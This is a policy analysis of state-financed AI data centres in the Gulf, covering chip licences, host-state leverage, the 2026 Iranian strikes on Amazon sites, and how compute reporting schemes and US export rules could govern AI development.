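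Amin wants to get more out of the state's money through a $10 billion venture fund that Humain is planning. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to set up a workforce in the country. This is a more direct use of capital than MGX's stake in Anthropic, because Humain asks for something specific in return. However, the fund brings in tenants, who decide what the chips compute, and does nothing to secure the chips themselves.

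### Qatar's reported allowance

Qatar has reportedly received an allowance of 300,000 chips. That would be more than eight times what the US Commerce Department licensed for either G42 or Humain in November 2025, and enough for nearly 600 megawatts of data centre capacity at 514 chips per megawatt. The figure should count as unconfirmed until someone matches it to a licence or an official announcement.

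Even an official figure might not mean much by itself. The UAE's May 2025 partnership provided for 500,000 chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, but six months later G42 had a licence for 35,000. Qatar would also have to get its chips without the UAE's new status, so the useful evidence would be the licences, who holds them, and deliveries.

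## Whether hosting data centres gives a state leverage

Gulf governments need American permission to get AI chips, but once the chips arrive, they control the land and power supply around them. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, published soon after the May 2025 deals, these governments could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips if they thought Washington was breaking its promises. They could also turn away new projects, charge more, or ask for military protection in return for hosting.

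### Refusing access

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares major hosts of AI compute to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. It argues that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that compute offline.

No Gulf state yet hosts enough compute to have much leverage. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. OpenAI, the main tenant, had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If its compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, it now has about 7 million, and losing the Abu Dhabi site would remove less than 4% of that. Replacing the lost capacity would be expensive while chips are scarce, but OpenAI could manage without it.

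The host would lose a good deal too. At full size, the planned 5-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the tenants left, the country would have power stations without customers. Washington could also take G42 off its list of approved chip buyers without notice.

Milder pressure is more realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its operator to work with local firms, and that a company that has already invested in the country finds it harder to refuse. Such pressure should work on Microsoft, which is putting $15 billion into the UAE, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). It should work less well at Stargate UAE, where most of the money at risk is Emirati because G42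 is paying for the buildings and probably the chips. A state that finances a data centre itself gives up some of the leverage it would have had over a foreign investor.

### Raising prices

A host has little room to charge more for a new project, because builders can go elsewhere. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE and the United States. The totals are similar, and energy is cheaper in the United States. GovAI doesn't count differences in how long a site takes to connect to the grid, where the UAE had an advantage before the war.

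In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that accounts for time, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life, and one in the UAE was worth 3.5% more before the war. A host that asked for more than about $350 million extra (less than two months of the site's revenue) would therefore have lost the project to the United States.

The host state can raise prices more once the chips are running, because a tenant that moves them earns nothing from them during the move. At the prices in the model, 100 megawatts of chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. But companies would remember a sudden increase when choosing their next site, and a tenant with a long fixed-price lease could challenge it in court.

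### What a host could do with seized chips

Suppose the UAE took over the 200-megawatt cluster at the end of 2026 and received no more chips. G42 probably owns the chips already, so the takeover would mean evicting the American operators and their tenant.

The cluster's share of world compute depends on how fast everybody else adds chips. The growth of 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI reports is for sales rather than for the total stock, so the sum has to add up each year's sales. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were new. Multiplying that by 2.5 for each later year gives:

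| End of | Added that year | World stock | Seized cluster's share | Share if 10% of its chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (seizure) | 33 million | 53 million | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 2029 | 521 million | 866 million | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The 10% failure rate is only an illustration, but the table shows that failures matter much less than the growth of everyone else's compute. That growth may slow. Epoch sees some signs of this, though they aren't statistically significant. Even if annual sales stayed at their 2026 level, the cluster's share would fall by almost two-thirds in three years, to 0.17%.

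The seized chips would still be useful for a while. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it had recorded, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the cluster achieved 40% of its theoretical speed, it could do as much work in

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5 million seconds

or about two months. So a host with enough skilled engineers could train a model on the scale of the largest of 2025, at a time when the leading developers were working with far more.

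Getting the cluster to work that well would be hard. The operators could delete their models and lock the accounts that manage the machines before they left. Nvidia could stop supplying spare parts, technical support and software updates. Technicians could strip some racks to repair others, but training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, and a single failure can interrupt all of them. Running existing models would be easier, since each copy needs only a few chips. The installed software would keep working, but newer models might not run on it, and nobody would fix its security flaws.

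The United States could also retaliate against Emirati investments, for example by freezing MGX's shares in Anthropic. MGX's paper gain on those shares alone was about $20 billion in November 2026, while 200 megawatts of data centre capacity costs about $7.6 billion, at $38 billion a gigawatt. A government might accept such losses if relations with Washington had already broken down, or if it thought AI had become too important to leave to foreign companies, but risking them would be a poor way to get a better deal.

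### Turning to Chinese suppliers

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* considers China a viable alternative to the United States for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. That may be true of AI models and ordinary cloud services, but Chinese companies can't supply chips in the quantities the Gulf wants. In May 2025 Malaysia announced a deployment of only 3,000 Huawei AI chips, which was to be the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China.

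Huawei's output has grown since then, but matching the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would take nearly 30% of the computing power it is due to produce in 2026. Epoch expects the full gigawatt to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, because the later buildings should get newer chips. Matching that would take Huawei more than two years at its 2026 rate. Huawei's chips also provide less computing power per megawatt. If 200 megawatts of them performed like those at Horinger, they would provide about 96,000 H100-equivalents, less than 40% of what Nvidia's chips should provide in Abu Dhabi.

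If a host state switched to Chinese chips, the United States would probably stop shipping it American ones, so the host would trade a large supply for a small one. Even so, the threat to switch has helped the Gulf states, because it works as long as some officials in Washington believe it. The Trump administration partly justified the 2025 deals by claiming that China would sell to the region if the United States didn't.

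### The attacks of 2026

The war with Iran tested how much leverage hosting data centres gives a state that is under attack. The first strike, on March 1, started a fire at an Amazon data centre in the UAE. Early in the war, Iran also hit a second Amazon site in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain later in March. An analyst quoted by Egypt Independent (2026) said operators had mostly prepared for cyberattacks, not drones or missiles.

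A ceasefire followed but collapsed. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites there, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues).

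On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three UAE zones. (A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate so that one fault doesn't stop them all.) Most customers had moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who had kept their only copy of their data in the lost zone could not recover it. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

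The outage is also some evidence of what happens when a company loses access to a host country. Amazon's cloud business had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $169 billion a year, while most of its Bahrain capacity was out of action. Local customers, including banks in the UAE, suffered more than Amazon did. But Bahrain had little data centre capacity, and a developer that lost a large AI cluster would be hurt more.

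Iran also threatened Stargate UAE in April, when its armed forces released a video that named the site as a target. A map in the video showed it next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. According to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was responding by replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller sites around the country. The proposals include underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, air defences, and space inside mountains for the most sensitive military work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the UAE had approved the plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

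Spreading the capacity over more sites would make it harder to destroy most of it in one attack, but each site would need its own protection. Walls and shielding for the servers add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to a security company that Fattah and colleagues consulted. Building underground costs about twice as much as building on the surface, according to an estimate in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Buildings and site works cost roughly $7 billion in a 1-gigawatt data centre, and doubling only that part would raise the total cost by about 18%.

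### What the war did to returns

Before the war, the Gulf's main attraction for builders was speed. Just Security's July 2026 article uses a cost model by two of its authors, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe in full. Connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months in the UAE, against 24 in the United States. The model adds up revenue, costs and taxes over the life of a data centre, giving less weight to money that arrives later. In the model, a year's delay costs an American site more than $500 million.

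Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran the model for a short war and a long one:

| | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

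In the model's long-war scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth of ten countries. The estimates are rough, and conditions could be better or worse than assumed. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were finished about three months later than G42 had hoped, half the delay assumed for a short war. But the government gave that site priority, and other builders may have waited longer for materials and workers.

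The assumed cost of insurance looks too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that was an annual price, insuring a whole data centre would cost 5% of its value a year, ten times the short-war figure. Owners may insure only part of the value, and the price may have fallen since.

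In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value, which would make up for the loss in a short war but not a long one. Higher demand for AI in general wouldn't help the UAE much, because it would raise revenue in Texas too. The UAE would need customers who particularly want their computing done in the Gulf, such as its own government.

An adviser to local data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors in the region were carrying on almost as before, while others preferred to wait. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open its Saudi data centres to customers in November 2026. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from the hyperscalers, the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers."

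### Whether hosting brought protection

Some Gulf leaders may have hoped that American data centres would give Washington a stronger reason to defend their countries. Shortly before the war, CSIS predicted that compute would bind the United States to the Gulf much as oil had, and more tightly than official American strategy acknowledged.

The best evidence for this is that the UAE came out of the first months of fighting with easier access to American chips, partly as a reward for its wartime support. American companies kept working on its main AI project. Mohammed Soliman's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026) also rejects the idea that companies should move their AI work to safer places. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran tried and failed to frighten investors away.

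Easier access to chips is not a promise of defence. Just Security notes that the AI deals didn't protect Abu Dhabi and Riyadh from the economic and security damage of a war that Washington had helped to start. The deals also didn't deter Iran from hitting Amazon's sites in March, or from hitting Bahrain again in July. Clancy and Naugle compare data centres to airfields, as places where an enemy can directly attack a state's power. The comparison fits the Gulf, because Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

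The effect of the data centres is hard to separate from the United States' other ties to the region. American forces were already based in the Gulf, which gave Washington reasons to defend it and Iran reasons to attack it. On the public evidence, the data centres gave Iran more targets without bringing a new American commitment to protect them. American air defences at the new sites would be a sign that this was changing. The UAE reportedly plans air defences there, but it isn't known who would supply or pay for them.

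The UAE can also reduce the risk by building abroad. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data over more places, and expected the UAE to remain active even if it had to look for sites in other countries. Iranian drones are much less of a danger to the campus MGX is helping to pay for in France, but the French government has whatever leverage comes with hosting it.

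## What state-financed compute means for governing AI

A government that can inspect or close a data centre can also order the company running it to report who uses the chips. Compute governance, the oversight of AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute, relies heavily on such orders. When states pay for their own data centres, more governments may have to agree before this oversight works.

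### Why chips are easier to oversee than software

A frontier model needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can move abroad. Chips are physical goods that regulators can count and sellers can refuse to supply, and only a few firms can make them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, nearly twice as much as Abu Dhabi's whole planned campus.

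The simplest thing a regulator can do is require reports, as the United States already does in one case. Since January 2026, companies that export certain Nvidia chips to China have had to give BIS, the American export control office, lists of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

A regulator can also set conditions for large training runs, such as safety tests before the developer releases the model. It then has to know which runs are large. The number of operations in a run is roughly

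chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

and the operator knows the number of chips and the time, because it bills the customer for them. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days for 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has extra duties for models above a tenth of it.

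The customer's bill gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained several small models or spent the time running finished ones. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a threshold set at the frontier would be about 70 times too low three years later. Better algorithms have the opposite effect of making a threshold too high, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute and stay under it.

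Finally, governments could use compute to verify an international agreement. Each would declare its large data centres, and the others would compare the declarations with chip sales, customs records and satellite images. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see location checks on chips as a good way to detect smuggling. An international agreement would need these checks too, because declarations are unreliable if hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing.

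Inspecting only the biggest sites would miss most AI compute. The roughly 60 sites on Epoch AI's list, including unfinished ones, total about 12 million H100-equivalents, as Liang reports, which is just over a quarter of what is already deployed. For most of the rest, a regulator would need records from the companies that operate smaller sites.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

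Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that data centre operators could keep records, check what AI developers say about their compute, and enforce rules by cutting customers off. This only helps a government with jurisdiction over the data centre. International law allows jurisdiction based on the site's location, under the territorial principle, or on the operator's nationality, under the nationality principle, which can reach data centres abroad.

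In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how far the nationality principle reaches. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. For each country, they asked an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects", then read the news articles, announcements and industry reports behind the answers. They stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024.

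Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They counted well-known cloud companies by default, but checked each case and removed companies that had only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose their number of chips, so they used investment as a stand-in for compute. The investment they recorded totalled $360 billion, including planned projects.

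| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same country as the data centre | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated projects that made up nearly half of the total investment and more than half of the AI investment. Domestic operators accounted for only 19% of the AI investment, though governments often present these projects as a route to digital sovereignty. Every AI project for which chip information was available used American-designed chips.

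The unidentified projects in the last row are the study's biggest weakness. The American share would stay at 48% of total investment and 56% of AI investment if American companies ran none of these projects, but would rise to 84% and 81% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is about 75% on either measure. American companies may well have a smaller share of the unidentified projects, because planned projects often have no announced operator and a small local company is less likely to make the news than Microsoft.

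The data on China are also thin. Richardson and colleagues note that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers. The search question probably favoured projects with a national label over ordinary commercial ones. The category of operator is also broad. The default list includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space to customers with their own machines. Such a company can cut the power to those machines, but it knows much less than a cloud company about what its customers compute.

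The study's data also predate Stargate UAE, Humain and the European gigafactories. Those projects could move the figures either way, since American companies are due to operate Stargate UAE, while European consortia are bidding to own the gigafactories.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the US government a possible legal claim over about 76% of world capacity, or 80% with the figure for AI projects. The 54% covers all data centres, so it understates the US share of AI compute. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because the host state may have a conflicting claim. An American order to an operator in France would work only if the company obeyed and the French government tolerated it.

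### The rule of November 19, 2026

American export controls used to depend mainly on where a chip went and who received it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent computing power from chips they weren't allowed to buy.

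The buyer's nationality already mattered for purchases, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 in guidance that *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes. The November rule extends the same idea to renting. It works like this:

1. Someone exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, and knows they are for a data centre that will serve companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
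2. The data centre will give those companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Sites that share work as one system count together.
3. The exporter then needs a licence, which BIS decides case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users, are exempt.

BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which a 1-megawatt data centre could power.

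That is tiny by frontier standards. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than 50 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. But the low threshold makes it harder to split a large job into small ones. A Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites.

The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable. The agency is taking comments until January 19, so details such as the threshold could still change.

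In the earlier example of a Chinese retailer that rents chips in Abu Dhabi to train a shopping assistant, the Emirati data centre would now need a licence if the retailer used more than about 760 H100s. The rule would apply whether G42 or Oracle ran the machines, because the United States bases its claim to jurisdiction on the chips. A state that pays for a data centre and runs it through its own company is therefore still covered. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements and a lower export status.

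Enforcement may be difficult. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and a customer can hide its owner. G42's planned monitoring system has the same weakness. The exemption for recommender systems is another problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that many recommender algorithms now run on large transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. An operator would see much the same hardware doing similar calculations whether a customer was training a recommender or a language model, so it might have to take the customer's word for which it was.

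BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it.

### How many governments a reporting scheme needs

Suppose governments agreed to collect and share reports on all large users of AI compute. The number of governments needed to cover 90% of the world's compute would depend on whether each one reported on the data centres in its territory or on those its companies operate.

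By location, the United States (72%) and China (about 10%) together cover 82%, so they need others with 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points. Epoch AI doesn't give a share for each of those countries in its headline figures, but the number of governments can be worked out for different assumptions:

| How the other 18 points are spread | Further governments needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One country has 8 points | 1 | 3 |
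| The largest has a fifth, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on | 3 | 5 |
| Nine countries have 2 points each | 4 | 6 |
| Thirty countries have 0.6 points each | 14 | 16 |

The last row uses the Oxford finding that 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI. An even spread is the worst case, since any larger host would reduce the number of governments needed. Real shares are surely uneven, so five or six governments seems a fair guess. That number may fall, because if the overall American share rose to the 78% that 何 gives for new compute in early 2026, and China stayed at 10%, the two countries would be only 2 points short of 90%.

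By operator, the sum is different. Assume that American companies operate everything in the United States, Chinese companies operate everything in China, and American companies operate 56% of the compute elsewhere, as in Richardson and colleagues' AI figures:

American operators: 72 + 0.56 × 18 ≈ 82%

Chinese operators: about 10%

That makes 92%, so two governments are enough. The result holds as long as American companies operate at least 44% of the compute outside the two countries, because 44% of that 18% is about 8 percentage points. If governments in the Gulf, Europe and Asia paid for data centres and had their own companies run them, the American share could drop below 44% and the scheme would need a third government. Two would still be enough if those governments let Oracle or Microsoft operate the sites.

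China is nearly indispensable on either count. Without it, every other country in the world would have to join to reach 90%, and even that would fall short if smuggling has been at the high end of Epoch's range.

Washington could do much to govern AI compute without other countries, because a law requiring the five largest owners to report on their chips would cover 71% of the world's AI compute. The owners would have to report where the chips are and which customers rent them, since Epoch's ownership figures include neither.

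A scheme that covers 90 per cent of the world's AI compute still leaves a lot out. If the world has about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the missing tenth is 5.3 million, three times what OpenAI was using in December 2025. A secret project could easily use those chips if they were in a few places, but hardly at all if they were spread across thousands of small server rooms without fast connections. A good scheme would therefore also limit the size of any single cluster outside it.

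### Whether more state owners would help or hurt

More participants usually make an agreement harder to reach. If each government independently had a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all would sign would be 81% with two governments and 53% with six. But no middle-sized host could veto a scheme meant to cover 90% of the world's compute. If the UAE refused, Japan or Malaysia could make up the missing share. The scheme could also do without both Stargate UAE and the seven European gigafactories, which together would have only about 3% of the world's compute in 2028.

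State ownership creates a conflict of interest, because the government that should inspect a data centre also profits from it. In the UAE, for example, the national security adviser controls G42. Secrecy is another problem, because governments tend to underreport public and partly public projects, which made up nearly all the supercomputers in Richardson and colleagues' sample. The UAE's armed forces can now import American AI chips without a licence, and a state is less likely to open a military site to inspectors than a commercial cloud site.

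Safety standards could also diverge. Conditions on training runs require some agreement about what is dangerous, whereas reporting requires only a common unit and threshold. If France demanded safety tests and Saudi Arabia didn't, a developer could train in Saudi Arabia. Humain would have a commercial reason to want lenient rules, because it needs large tenants to fill its data centres. A state that had paid $38 billion for a gigawatt would also resist any rule that left it idle. At $8.5 billion a year, 90 idle days would cost about $2.1 billion, though the cost would be much smaller if the machines could keep running existing models.

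On the other hand, a scheme run entirely from Washington would be unstable. A future president could end reporting as quickly as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, or use other countries' records for commercial advantage. In a similar case, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT, the payment messaging network, after 2001. The EU got written limits on their use only in 2007, after newspapers had revealed the practice. Governments with their own compute could ask for such limits in advance, since they would have data to offer in return.

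It may even be useful for two governments to have a claim on the same data centre. The UAE could report on Stargate UAE as its host, and the United States could report on it through OpenAI and Oracle. If the two reports differed, someone would have to explain why. Epoch found a sign of chip smuggling through a similar comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. For reporting, then, better checks and wider acceptance seem to justify including a few more signatories. For limits on training, the conflicts of interest matter more, and a small group of governments would probably be easier to hold to common standards.

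### Pacing frontier AI and the US-China talks

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

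An American law could cover the five frontier developers in Epoch's estimates without foreign help, since all five are American or have American owners. To block a training run, officials would need to hear about it in advance from the developer or the operator. The waiting period would be harder to check, because using a model to help with AI research means running it rather than training it, and from the outside this looks much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know which jobs belonged to the developer's own research, as well as where the chips are.

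Developers elsewhere would be free to carry on, so the proposals need to involve China. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. If compute is counted by who operates it, these two governments could cover 90% of the world's total by themselves, provided each could make its companies report on their foreign sites and the other believed the reports.

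Smuggled chips would complicate any such deal, because a truthful Chinese declaration would have to include them, and Chinese companies won't willingly list chips that Washington could use as evidence against their suppliers. The United States might have to promise not to prosecute on the basis of the declarations, which would mean giving up some enforcement of its export controls in return for a more accurate count of chips.

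The November rule involves a similar choice. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures. But Washington can probably observe a Chinese developer's compute most easily when the developer rents it from an American cloud company. If the developer moves its work to Huawei chips at home, or to smuggled ones, it will have less compute, but the United States will know less about how that compute is used. BIS could keep some of this information by granting licences on condition that the operator reports how much compute each Chinese customer uses.
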